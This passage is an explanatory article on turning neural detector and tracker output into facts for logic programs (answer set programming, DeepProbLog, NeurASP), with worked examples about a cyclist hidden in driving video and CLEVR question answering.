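# Explaining what detectors and trackers see with logic programs

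## What do detectors, trackers and logic programs each do?

Neural networks can find the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a video and follow each one from frame to frame, but they give no readable reasons for what they report. Some researchers pass those reports to a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules. Software called a solver uses the program to derive conclusions about what is happening in the scene, and a reader can trace any conclusion back to the rules and observations behind it. Most of the examples come from driving video and from answering questions about images.

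*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) describes a car that signals and turns right while a cyclist rides just ahead of it on the right-hand side. The turning car briefly blocks the camera's view of the cyclist, and until she reappears, the detector's output contains a car but no cyclist. A human driver following behind knows that the cyclist is still there and could explain that she went behind the car. To give the same explanation, a machine needs a detector, a tracker and some way of reasoning about their output, which the logic program provides.

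### Boxes and tracks

A detector is a neural network that takes in one image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "car" or "traffic light", and a confidence score. In the transformer-based design that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the network starts from a fixed set of learned "object queries", updates each one with features from the image, and turns each into a class label, a box centre and a box size. Older designs work differently, but their output is much the same. Later stages receive only this list, which does not include why the network drew a box in one place or drew none in another.

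Confidence scores may not be comparable across systems, even though they look like probabilities. *D-FINE-seg* (2026) compared two detectors using a cut-off of 0.25 for one and 0.5 for the other, because the two networks spread their scores differently. A box with a score of 0.4 would pass the first cut-off and fail the second. Whoever builds the system chooses the cut-off, and any object that scores below it is discarded before the logic program applies its rules.

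Detectors also still miss objects. Among detectors fast enough for live video, *GTR* (2026) reaches an average precision of 59.4 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The score also drops for false alarms and badly placed boxes, so it doesn't imply that the network misses four objects in ten. Still, objects are missed often enough that when a detector reports nothing at a spot on the road, this is weak evidence that the spot is empty.

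A detector processes each image separately, so nothing in its output links the cyclist in frame 39 to the cyclist in frame 40. A tracker adds that link, usually through *tracking by detection*, which means running the detector on each frame and then joining each object's boxes over time into a track. According to Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, this approach still dominates the field. They start from SORT, a deliberately simple tracker that Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, built from parts that were already decades old.

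For every new frame, SORT first predicts where each tracked object should now be. It stores seven numbers per object: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, the box's area, its aspect ratio, and the speeds at which the first three are changing. It assumes that those speeds stay constant. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, then corrects the prediction once a detection arrives. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026) writes the correction as

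$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(z_t - H_t\,\hat{x}_{t|t-1})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t|t-1}$ is the prediction for frame $t$, $z_t$ is the detected box, $H_t$ converts the stored numbers into the form of a measurement, and the gain $K_t$ sets how far to move from the prediction towards the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a box centre at pixel 500, the detector puts it at 508, and the gain for that coordinate is 0.75. The new estimate is 500 + 0.75 × 8 = 506. If no detection arrives, the filter makes no correction and the estimate keeps moving at its old speed.

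Next the tracker has to decide which detection belongs to which track. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Suchan and colleagues give the box coordinates for a frame in which a car has just gone behind a bus. The detector's box for the bus has its left edge at pixel 8 and its top edge at 305, and is 992 pixels wide and 333 high. The tracker's predicted box has its left edge at 48 and its top edge at 294, and is 915 wide and 350 high. The two boxes overlap in a rectangle of 915 by 333, or 304,695 square pixels. Their areas are 330,336 and 320,250. Adding these and subtracting the overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice, gives 345,891. The IoU is therefore 304,695 / 345,891, or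 about 0.88, which is a safe match.

The car's predicted box has an IoU of only about 0.03 with that same bus detection, which correctly keeps the tracker from matching the bus to the car. But slightly more than half of the car's predicted box lies inside the bus's box, and the IoU is tiny because the bus is so much bigger. IoU is useful for judging whether two boxes could belong to the same object, but it is a poor measure of how much of one object is covered by another, so a program that reasons about hidden objects needs a separate test for that.

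Once every pair has a score, the tracker chooses the pairing with the highest total, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Taking the highest-scoring pair first can give a lower total. Suppose track 1 overlaps detection A by 0.6 and detection B by 0.5, while track 2 overlaps A by 0.5 and B not at all. Matching track 1 to A first would leave track 2 with no overlapping detection, for a total of 0.6. The algorithm instead matches track 1 to B and track 2 to A, for a total of 1.0. SORT then discards any pair whose overlap is below a set minimum.

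While the car hides the cyclist, the detector doesn't detect her, so her track has no match. In Bewley and colleagues' experiments, the tracker deleted a track after a single frame without a match and gave the object a new identity if it reappeared. They chose this because they considered such cases rare and thought that handling them would add complexity for little benefit. Later trackers keep lost tracks longer. Yang and colleagues continue a lost track on predictions alone for a set number of frames, in case a matching detection appears. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a tracker for drone video, does the same. It also makes a second pass over low-confidence detections, because a partly hidden object is often still detected, but with a low score.

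A tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for many frames may well give the cyclist the same identity after the turn. Until it matches her again, it holds only a predicted box and a count of frames without a match. The count rises in the same way whether she went behind the car or the detector missed her in plain view. The distinction hardly affects whether identities stay consistent, but it is very important to a driver, or to anyone who later asks what the system knew about the scene.

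### A small program, run by hand

Answer set programming (ASP) is a kind of logic programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver. The solver returns every consistent set of conclusions, or the cheapest ones. Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*, set out the standard version of the language. The following program, in the closely related notation of a widely used solver, is enough to handle the cyclist:

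```
track(cyclist).   track(car).   track(pedestrian).
detected(car).    detected(pedestrian).
overlaps(cyclist,car).   overlaps(cyclist,pedestrian).
nearer(car,cyclist).

lost(T) :- track(T), not detected(T).

1 { hidden(T,U) : overlaps(T,U) ; missed(T) } 1 :- lost(T).

:- hidden(T,U), not nearer(U,T).

:~ hidden(T,U). [1,T,U]
:~ missed(T).   [3,T]
```

The first four lines are facts. Each is an atom, a single statement such as `detected(car)`, followed by a full stop. Three objects have tracks, and the detector found two of them in the current frame. The cyclist's predicted box overlaps the boxes of the car and the pedestrian, and the car is nearer to the camera than the cyclist is. For now, we can assume that somebody typed these facts in.

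The next line is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. So an object T is lost if it has a track and `not detected(T)` holds. Here `not` means that the solver *cannot derive* `detected(T)` from the program; it does not require evidence that the detector failed to find T. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analysed this way of reasoning, in which one concludes "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. The second line states that the car and the pedestrian are detected, so the rule does not apply to them. No fact or rule yields `detected(cyclist)`, so the solver derives `lost(cyclist)`.

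The next rule is a choice rule. For every lost object, it requires the solver to pick exactly one item from the list in braces (the 1 on the left is the minimum and the 1 on the right is the maximum). The list contains "hidden behind U" for each U that the object overlaps, and "missed by the detector". The candidates for the cyclist are "hidden behind the car", "hidden behind the pedestrian" and "missed by the detector".

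The line with nothing to the left of `:-` is an integrity constraint, which eliminates any candidate in which its conditions hold. This one eliminates candidates in which an object is hidden behind something that is not nearer to the camera. The first candidate remains because the program contains `nearer(car,cyclist)`, but the second is eliminated because `nearer(pedestrian,cyclist)` can't be derived from the program.

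Two answer sets remain, and the last two lines rank them. These lines are weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a stated penalty. The penalty is 1 for treating an object as hidden and 3 for assuming a detector error.

| Candidate | Survives the veto? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden(cyclist,car)` | yes | 1 |
| `hidden(cyclist,pedestrian)` | no | none, since it is no answer set |
| `missed(cyclist)` | yes | 3 |

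The solver can return both answer sets or only the one with the lowest total weight, in which the cyclist is behind the car. A programmer chose the weights, 1 and 3, and nothing in the video determines them, so the ranking is only as good as the reasons for that choice. If the two weights were swapped, the solver would use the same facts but rank first the answer set in which the detector is at fault.

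The letters in the square brackets affect the sum. Under Calimeri and colleagues' definition, the solver gathers the broken weak constraints into a set and adds up their weights, so identical entries count only once. With `[3,T]`, two missed objects add 6 to the total. With just `[3]`, their entries would be identical, and the total would be 3 however many objects the detector had missed. A weight can also carry a priority level. The solver compares totals at higher levels first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

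Deleting `nearer(car,cyclist)` from the program makes the constraint rule out the first candidate too, which leaves "missed" as the only answer, with a penalty of 3. Adding `detected(cyclist)` instead removes `lost(cyclist)` and everything derived from it, so the solver returns a single answer set with no penalty. ASP is called *nonmonotonic* because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. This suits perception, where the next frame may overturn the interpretation of the current one.

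So far "consistent set of conclusions" has been a loose phrase. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, give the exact test. First replace the variables by actual objects in every possible way. Take a candidate set of atoms, and delete every rule that contains `not a` for some atom `a` in the candidate. In the rules that are left, strike out the `not` conditions. The result is a program without negation. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies that program and no smaller part of it would do. (A choice rule counts as shorthand for some either-or rules plus a constraint on how many items to pick.)

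Suppose we add `lost(car)` to a candidate that already contains `detected(car)`. Because the car is detected, the test deletes the only rule that could have produced `lost(car)`. A smaller set without `lost(car)` satisfies the remaining rules, so the candidate fails. The test ensures that every atom in an answer set has a rule whose conditions hold, and that no atoms are justified only by each other. We can therefore always explain a conclusion such as `hidden(cyclist,car)` by pointing to the rule that produced it.

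### When missing information counts as false

The program ruled out the pedestrian because it had no fact stating that the pedestrian is nearer than the cyclist. It had no fact stating that the pedestrian is farther away, either. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption, under which a statement is assumed false if there is no proof of it. The assumption is sensible for a railway timetable, since a train that the timetable omits does not run. It is much less sensible for a camera, because the pedestrian may really be nearer and the distance measurement may have returned no value in that frame. The program would then have ruled out a real possibility, and its explanation would look the same.

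Reiter also showed that the assumption can produce contradictions, though never in databases made up only of facts and plain if-then rules. Suppose a database records that either the cyclist is hidden or the detector missed her, but does not settle which. Neither alternative can be proved, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. ASP avoids this by giving each alternative its own answer set and applying the assumption inside each.

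The more practical remedy is a second kind of negation. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, argued that ordinary logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information, and they added a "not" that a program has to establish positively. In ASP it is a minus sign. Compare two rules for whether a lane is free:

```
free(L) :- lane(L), not occupied(L).
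free(L) :- lane(L), -occupied(L).
```

Under the first rule, the program derives that the lane is free whenever it cannot derive that something occupies it, including when a turning car hides the cyclist. Under the second, it derives that the lane is free only if another rule or fact shows that the lane is empty. The rules differ by a few characters, but only the second is safe to use for driving in this scene.

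### From observation to cause

Most of what people expect from logic is deduction. From "a camera gets no image of an object behind a car" and "the cyclist is behind the car" it follows that the camera gets no image of the cyclist. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The cyclist problem runs the other way. The missing detection is the given, and the position behind the car is what one wants to find out. Reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it is *abduction*. Put formally, with background knowledge $B$ and an observation $O$, one looks for a hypothesis $H$ that is consistent with $B$ and for which

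$$B \wedge H \models O$$

where the sign $\models$ means that whatever stands on the left guarantees what stands on the right. Suchan and colleagues put the interpretation of driving video in this form, and they have the solver look for the pairing of detections with tracks and the events that explain it at the same time.

Abduction can reach a wrong conclusion, because many hypotheses may account for one observation and the true one may not be among those considered. In the small program, the rule for `lost` is plain deduction, and the choice rule does the abductive part by listing the hypotheses that the programmer thought of. The programmer also took a shortcut by listing "hidden" and "missed" as causes without writing a rule that derives the missing detection from the cyclist's being hidden. If the cyclist had turned into a driveway, out of the camera's view, neither hypothesis would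 fit. The solver would still return whichever one had the lower penalty, and its output would not show that a third cause was possible.

The program also covers just one frame, whereas being behind a car is a condition that lasts. The *event calculus* is a set of logical rules for that. Events happen at a time, and they start or end properties, which specialists call fluents. A property that has started goes on holding until some event ends it. In simplified form:

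```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), starts(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), frame(T), not ended(F,T).
ended(F,T)   :- occurs(E,T), ends(E,F).
```

Suppose the cyclist goes behind the car at frame 40 and comes out at frame 65. The first event starts the property "hidden behind the car" and the second ends it. At frame 50 the camera can't see her, but the middle rule has carried the property forward one frame at a time, so it still follows from the program that she is there. This again relies on `not`, because the property holds when the solver cannot derive that anything ended it. The driver in the car behind makes roughly the same inference without thinking, but the tracker's count of unmatched frames cannot express it.

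### What there is to explain

Researchers call such systems *neurosymbolic* because they combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which work on explicit statements and rules. Some neurosymbolic systems build the logic into the network by turning rules into smooth mathematical functions that the network can train on. Others, including a detector and tracker that feed an ASP solver, keep the network and the reasoning program as separate components connected by an interface. In the simplest version of this design, a programmer can rewrite the rules without retraining the network, and can replace the detector with a better one without changing the rules, except perhaps for a threshold or two.

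The logic program starts from the finished list of boxes, so it can't explain why the network produced them. Someone who watches a self-driving car brake behind the turning car might ask why the network returned a car with high confidence and no cyclist. The answer depends on the pixels and the network's learned weights, and the logic program can only repeat the entry in the list.

Or they might ask about the interpretation, such as why the system treats the cyclist as present and behind the car. The logic program is well suited to this question. Her track had no detection in this frame, her predicted box overlapped the car's, the car was nearer to the camera, and the program gives being hidden a smaller penalty than a detector fault. A person can look up and dispute each of these facts and rules.

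Whether the logic program can also explain the car's actions depends on how it is connected to the controls. If the command to brake came from a rule with `hidden(cyclist,car)` among its conditions, the decision can be traced back to the detector's bounding boxes. But Suchan and colleagues design their system as one module in a larger control architecture, to which it supplies a description of the scene. The part that steers and brakes could be another neural network that makes little or no use of that description. The module could then give an accident investigator a correct and fully traceable account of where the cyclist was without explaining why the car failed to brake.

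## How do a network's detections become facts for a logic program?

The program for the hidden cyclist started from facts such as `overlaps(cyclist,car)`, which we assumed somebody had typed in. A working system has to produce these facts automatically for every frame, from the detector's boxes and scores and the tracker's predictions. This takes several conversions, and each one drops information that the logic program cannot recover.

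### From boxes to atoms

The first conversion is little more than a change of format. For the frame in which the car goes behind the bus, Suchan and colleagues give the solver facts like these:

```
det(det_1, bus, 99).    box2d(det_1, 8, 305, 992, 333).
trk(trk_12, bus).       box2d(trk_12, 48, 294, 915, 350).
trk(trk_13, car).       box2d(trk_13, 904, 473, 181, 108).
iou(trk_13, det_1, 3022).
```

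The first line records a bus detected with a confidence of 0.99, and its box. The next two lines give the boxes the tracker predicted for the bus and the car. The solver calculates only with whole numbers, so the confidence appears as 99 and the IoU of about 0.03 as 3022 hundred-thousandths.

The numbers in `box2d` are the left edge, the top edge, the width and the height. Other systems write the left, top, right and bottom edges, and the atom doesn't show which convention it follows. If a programmer read the last two numbers of the detected bus as its right and bottom edges, the bus would shrink to a strip 28 pixels high, and the solver would use that strip without reporting an error.

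These atoms also contain nothing about a car's indicator lights or the road surface. If a rule needs that information, another network has to supply it. Suchan and colleagues run two additional networks, one that labels regions of the image as road, pavement, building and so on, and one that finds lane markings.

### From coordinates to relations

Rules about hiding or overtaking need relations between objects rather than pixel numbers. A common source is the interval algebra that James Allen devised in 1983 for periods of time. It classifies two intervals by the order of their end points, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Cardinal Directions between Extended Objects*, set out. Here A runs from a₁ to a₂ and B from b₁ to b₂:

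| Relation of A to B | Order of end points | Relation of B to A |
|---|---|---|
| before | a₁ < a₂ < b₁ < b₂ | after |
| meets | a₁ < a₂ = b₁ < b₂ | met by |
| overlaps | a₁ < b₁ < a₂ < b₂ | overlapped by |
| starts | a₁ = b₁ < a₂ < b₂ | started by |
| during | b₁ < a₁ < a₂ < b₂ | contains |
| finishes | b₁ < a₁ < a₂ = b₂ | finished by |
| equals | a₁ = b₁ < a₂ = b₂ | equals |

Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two intervals. A box covers one interval across the image and another down it, so two boxes stand in one of 13 × 13 = 169 relations. These relations form the *rectangle algebra*. Suchan and colleagues use it, and *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (2023) applies it to the boxes around vehicles in traffic.

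Horizontally, the predicted box for the bus runs from 48 to 963 (its left edge plus its width) and the one for the car runs from 904 to 1085. Since 48 < 904 < 963 < 1085, the car is "overlapped by" the bus. Vertically, the bus runs from 294 to 644 and the car from 473 to 581, so the car is "during" the bus. The full relation is the pair (overlapped by, during). In the picture, the car's box extends past the right edge of the bus's box and lies within its height.

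Everyday words cover many of the 169 relations at once. "Part of" covers 16 of them, because on each axis the smaller box may start, finish, equal or lie during the larger one. "Overlapping" covers 81. A programmer can skip the full list and write the comparisons directly, with `x(A,A1,A2)` for the horizontal extent of A and `y(A,A3,A4)` for the vertical:

```
left_of(A,B) :- x(A,A1,A2), x(B,B1,B2), A2 <= B1.
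overlap(A,B) :- x(A,A1,A2), x(B,B1,B2), A1 < B2, B1 < A2,
                y(A,A3,A4), y(B,B3,B4), A3 < B4, B3 < A4, A != B.
part_of(A,B) :- x(A,A1,A2), x(B,B1,B2), B1 <= A1, A2 <= B2,
                y(A,A3,A4), y(B,B3,B4), B3 <= A3, A4 <= B4, A != B.
```

Other programmers define the same words differently. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) counts an object as left of another if its left edge is farther left. The bus is left of the car by that definition but not by the rule above, because their boxes overlap. Readers of an explanation therefore need to see the rule to know what "left of" means.

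All of these are relations within the image, but the cyclist program also needed to know which object was nearer to the camera. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, a system from 2020, infer this from the lower edges of the boxes. They assume that the camera is at the same height as the objects, so the box that reaches lower in the image belongs to the nearer object. The bus reaches down to pixel 644 and the car to 581, so the rule correctly places the bus nearer. But a traffic light in the same frame ends at pixel 261, so the rule would place it behind the bus regardless of its actual distance. Yang and colleagues combine the rule with typical sizes. If a "car" is nearer than a person but has a smaller box, their program derives that it is a toy car.

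The relations also leave out amounts, such as how much two boxes overlap. The bus's predicted box covers 59 of the car's 181 pixels of width, and its detected box, whose right edge is at 1000, covers 96. The relation is "overlapped by" in both cases, and would be even if the overlap were a single pixel. But a shift of one pixel can turn "meets" into "overlaps", although detectors seldom place an edge that exactly.

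*PAA* (Eggert, 2026) is a probabilistic version of Allen's algebra that treats the end points of intervals as uncertain. The probability of each relation is the share of possible end-point positions in which it holds. Suppose one box ends at pixel 500, the next begins at 503, and each edge has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The gap then averages 3 pixels with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the first box is left of the second with a probability of about 0.76. An ordinary program would state "left of" as a fact, without a probability. Eggert works mainly with times and treats space as an extension.

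### Cutting off low scores

The label of a box is uncertain too, and so is whether the box contains an object at all. Suppose a car approaches what may be a pedestrian crossing, and the detector returns three boxes. Box 1 is a crossing sign (0.9) or an advertisement (0.1). Box 2 is a pedestrian (0.4) or a post (0.6), and box 3 is a cyclist (0.4) or a bin (0.6). Two rules cover the case:

```
wait :- label(b1,crossing), label(b2,pedestrian).
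wait :- label(b1,crossing), label(b3,cyclist).
```

The simplest method is to keep every label that scores above a cut-off and treat it as certain. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program receives a crossing, a post and a bin, and cannot derive `wait`. If the detector has no classes for posts and bins, the system drops boxes 2 and 3, and the solver gets the same facts as it would for an empty crossing. Under a rule such as `go :- not wait`, the car goes, because discarding a pedestrian label with a score of 0.4 has the same effect as detecting no pedestrian.

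One remedy is to pass weak detections to the logic program and apply the thresholds in its rules. In one motorway frame, Suchan and colleagues give the solver cars with confidences as low as 22 and 25. Their rules use separate thresholds for continuing a track, resuming a halted one and starting a new one. A programmer could similarly derive `possible_pedestrian` from any score above 0.2 and let the car proceed only if that atom is absent. The weak detection would then also appear in the explanation. Suchan and colleagues call their handling of uncertainty naive and suggest a probabilistic form of ASP as a next step.

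Where should the cut-off be? Eiter and colleagues, at TU Wien, argue that a fixed number ignores how a particular network spreads its scores. They worked with CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres, with questions about them. Two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes give 96 classes, and the detector scores every box on all of them. The cut-off for these class scores is

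$$\theta = \max(\mu - \alpha\sigma,\ 0)$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the highest class score of each box in a validation set, and the designer chooses $\alpha$. A well-trained network might have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a cut-off of 0.85 when $\alpha = 2$. A poorly trained one with 0.6 and 0.2 would have a cut-off of 0.2, so more candidates pass when the network is less reliable. If no class reaches the cut-off, the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

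A separate, fixed cut-off on each box's score determines whether the program receives the object at all. Eiter and colleagues tried 0.25 and 0.5. With their least-trained network, the higher value raised precision (the share of reported objects that were right) from 83.77% to 97.17%, but lowered recall (the share of real objects that the network found) from 71.23% to 44.41%. When they passed on only the top class of each box, the higher value also reduced correct answers from 64.39% to 42.33%. Even with the best-trained network, correct answers fell from 97.01% to 95.05%. A few false objects therefore did less harm to question answering than missing ones.

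### Letting the solver choose

Eiter and colleagues also tested a version that passes on every class above $\theta$. For each box, a choice rule makes the solver pick exactly one of them, and a weak constraint charges a penalty of $-1000 \ln s$ for a class with score $s$, up to a maximum of 5,000. Logarithms turn products into sums, so apart from rounding and the maximum, the cheapest combination is the one whose scores have the highest product. For the crossing, with all labels passed on, this gives:

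| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | `wait`? | Penalty | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossing | post | bin | no | 1,127 | 0.324 |
| crossing | pedestrian | bin | yes | 1,532 | 0.216 |
| crossing | post | cyclist | yes | 1,532 | 0.216 |
| crossing | pedestrian | cyclist | yes | 1,937 | 0.144 |
| advertisement | either | either | no | 3,325 or more | 0.100 in all |

The optimal answer set still contains no reason to wait. But the program now includes the alternatives, and other rules can lead the solver to choose them. Eiter and colleagues give the example of a picture with one red cylinder, which the network scores higher for blue than for red. The question is what shape the red object has. A constraint eliminates every answer set that yields no answer, so the solver has to treat the cylinder as red and answers correctly.

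This works because every CLEVR question has exactly one answer. A question put to a driving system may have none, as when someone asks which way the cyclist was heading and there was no cyclist. Requiring an answer would then push the solver to relabel some other object, such as a bin, as a cyclist and give a confident but false answer.

### Attaching probabilities

If we read the scores as probabilities, the three combinations in the table that require waiting add up to 0.216 + 0.216 + 0.144 = 0.576. The car therefore probably has to wait, even though nobody is on the crossing in the single most probable combination. A system that reports only the optimal answer set misses this.

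Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) compute such totals in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply those probabilities. It treats the labels for one box as mutually exclusive alternatives. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) explains that separate probabilistic facts would not work, because ProbLog treats them as independent. With "pedestrian" at 0.4 and "post" at 0.6 as separate facts, box 2 would have a 0.24 chance of being both and a 0.24 chance of being neither.

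The probability of `wait` is 0.576, which is less than the sum of the probabilities of its two derivations. Each derivation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the sum is 0.72, but this counts the case with both a pedestrian and a cyclist twice. That case has a probability of 0.144, and subtracting it once gives 0.576. If the pedestrian and the cyclist had scored 0.6 each, the sum would have been 1.08, and a probability can't be greater than 1.

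Treating the two derivations as independent gives 1 − 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.59, which is also wrong. Both derivations depend on the same sign, and if it is really an advertisement, they fail together. The shared fact has to enter the calculation once:

$$P(\text{wait}) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.576$$

Manhaeve and colleagues give a burglar-alarm example of the same form, where adding the probabilities of the derivations gives 0.15 but the correct answer is 0.14. Adding is correct only when the derivations exclude each other. In another of their examples, two images of digits can sum to 1 as 0 + 1 (probability 0.8 × 0.6) or as 1 + 0 (0.1 × 0.2). These can't both be true, so the total probability is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

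This bookkeeping becomes slow when many derivations overlap. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) classifies it as #P-complete, a class of counting problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Later versions of ProbLog compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that counts each case once. Evaluating the circuit is quick, but the circuit can become very large.

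NeurASP attaches probabilities to ASP programs instead. It turns the network's output into choice rules over all classes, much as in the table. An ASP program can have several answer sets for the same labels, so Yang and colleagues divide the product of the label probabilities equally among them. If the labels in the cyclist scene together have a probability of 0.8, and the rules allow both "hidden behind the car" and "missed by the detector", each explanation gets 0.4. Nothing in the video supports this even split, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

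Eiter and colleagues compared these approaches on 15,000 CLEVR questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for networks trained for 25, 50 and 200 rounds, and the total running time for the 200-round network. The cut-off for boxes is 0.25 throughout.

| What the solver receives | 25 rounds | 50 rounds | 200 rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class only | 64.39% | 92.93% | 97.01% | 87 |
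| Classes above $\theta$, with $\alpha = 2$ | 84.09% | 93.17% | 96.94% | 130 |
| NeurASP, all 96 classes | 86.09% | 96.74% | 98.53% | 4,364 |
| ProbLog, top three classes | 83.84% | 96.25% | 98.33% | 6,463 |

Passing the network's alternatives to the logic program helped a lot when the network was poor, but hardly at all when it was good. NeurASP got the most answers right but took over thirty times as long as the version with the cut-off. With the best network, NeurASP also gave slightly more wrong answers (1.45% against 1.01%), while the cut-off version more often gave no answer, which may be safer in a car. The cut-off has to be reasonably strict to save time. With the least-trained network, raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 2.5 increased the running time from 154 to 3,656 seconds.

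### What the scores have to mean

The figure of 0.576 is reliable only if the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match its success rate, so that about 40% of the boxes it labels "pedestrian" with a score of 0.4 really contain a pedestrian. If, for small and distant figures, 70% of the boxes scored 0.4 contain the pedestrian or cyclist reported, the true probability that the car has to wait is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.82. If only 10% do, it is about 0.17. The program would return 0.576 in both cases, without any error in its derivation.

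Scores that add up to 1 are not necessarily calibrated. DeepProbLog requires scores to add up to 1, and networks usually meet this requirement by rescaling their outputs with a final formula. Eiter and colleagues had to rescale their detector's scores before using them in ProbLog. They point out that this did not change the top answer, which depends only on the relative order of the scores. Scores that are off by a common factor therefore don't affect the choice of the best candidate, but they can give the wrong result in a rule such as "brake if the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.05".

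One can check calibration by collecting labelled frames, grouping the boxes by score and counting how many in each group are right. The check has to cover the conditions in which the system will run, because a detector that is calibrated by day may not be at night. It also has to be repeated whenever someone replaces the detector, so the swap takes more work than the separation of network and rules suggests. Even with calibrated scores, the calculation for the crossing assumes that the labels of boxes 2 and 3 are independent. They may not be, since low sun in the camera could make the detector miss both the pedestrian and the cyclist.

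### Training the network through the rules

So far, we have assumed that the network is already trained. DeepProbLog and NeurASP can also train it through the rules, using labels only for the final conclusion. Suppose the only label on the crossing frame is "wait". In the formula for $P(\text{wait})$, raising the pedestrian score by 0.01 raises the result by 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0054, and the same holds for the cyclist score. Training therefore raises both scores, even though the frame may contain only a pedestrian or only a cyclist. The network can learn to tell them apart from many frames with different combinations.

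Turning detections into facts normally requires an image that has already been divided into objects. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) drop that requirement in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*. Their system, DeepObjectLog, divides an image into a fixed number of "slots". For each slot, a network estimates the probability that the slot holds an object and the probability of each class, and ProbLog sums over all the possibilities. The logic program therefore handles uncertainty about whether an object exists, whereas the CLEVR pipeline settles this beforehand with a cut-off.

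Colamonaco and colleagues tested DeepObjectLog on images of up to three handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. They trained on three quarters of the possible digit combinations and tested on the rest. DeepObjectLog got 90.0% of the sums right on these held-out combinations, compared with 52.3% for the best purely neural competitor and 35.8% for a system with the same rules but no slots. On combinations like those in training, the best neural competitor did better than DeepObjectLog, with 98.9% against 94.3%. When the images contained five digits, more than any in training, DeepObjectLog's accuracy fell to 44.1%, while the next best system reached 25.1%.

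For explanations, identifying the objects correctly matters more than getting the sum right. On the new combinations, DeepObjectLog identified the objects correctly only 65.5% of the time, so some of the correct sums must have come from wrong digits. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. An explanation that listed those digits would be false even though the sum was correct.

Training through rules has also been slow. For every training example, NeurASP has to find all the answer sets that would produce the given label, calculate the probability of each, and work out how each should change the network. Rader and Russo (2026) sped up all of these steps in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*. The answer sets depend on the label and not on the image, so a data set of 30,000 pairs of digits with only 19 different sums needs only 19 calls to the solver. They also replaced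 loops with operations on whole arrays. For 10,000 answer sets, this cut the time to calculate the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.004 seconds, and the time to work out the changes to the network from 24 to 0.03 seconds.

Training on sums of two digits now takes 27 seconds, down from about ten minutes. Learning to check whether a given digit appears among five images takes 12 minutes, down from over four hours. Rader and Russo also built harder tasks from photographs of playing cards, with 52 classes. Learning from the total value of four cards, where a label has 40,130 answer sets on average, takes the new version just under 18 hours and would have taken the old one more than 100 days. Accuracy is now a tighter limit than training time. The network named 98% of the cards correctly after training on two-card totals, but 86% after training on four-card totals, and it got only 60% of the four-card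 totals right.

Storing answer sets would probably help less with driving video than with the card tasks, where the rules and the number of cards stay the same, so one stored list works for thousands of images. In traffic, the boxes and their relations enter the program as facts and change with every frame, so two frames with the same label can have different answer sets. The faster array operations would still help, but the solver would have to run far more often.

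## How can a logic program explain why an object disappeared?

When a car drives behind a bus, the facts for the next frame contain a track for the car but no detection that matches it. The car may be behind the bus, it may have left the picture, or the detector may have missed it. To choose among these explanations, a program needs a list of possible events, a test of whether each event would explain the missing detection, and a way to rank the events that pass.

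### Perception as abduction

The method comes from robotics. *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation* (Shanahan, 1996) described how a mobile robot could build a map by looking for objects whose positions and shapes would explain its sensor readings. *Perception as Abduction* (Shanahan, 2005) presented a general theory of robot perception based on this approach, which also covers incomplete data, attention and combining several sensors. Suchan, Bhatt and their co-authors took their definition of visual explanation from that theory.

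Shanahan, in *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation*, writes the core of it as

$$\Sigma \wedge \Delta \models \Gamma$$

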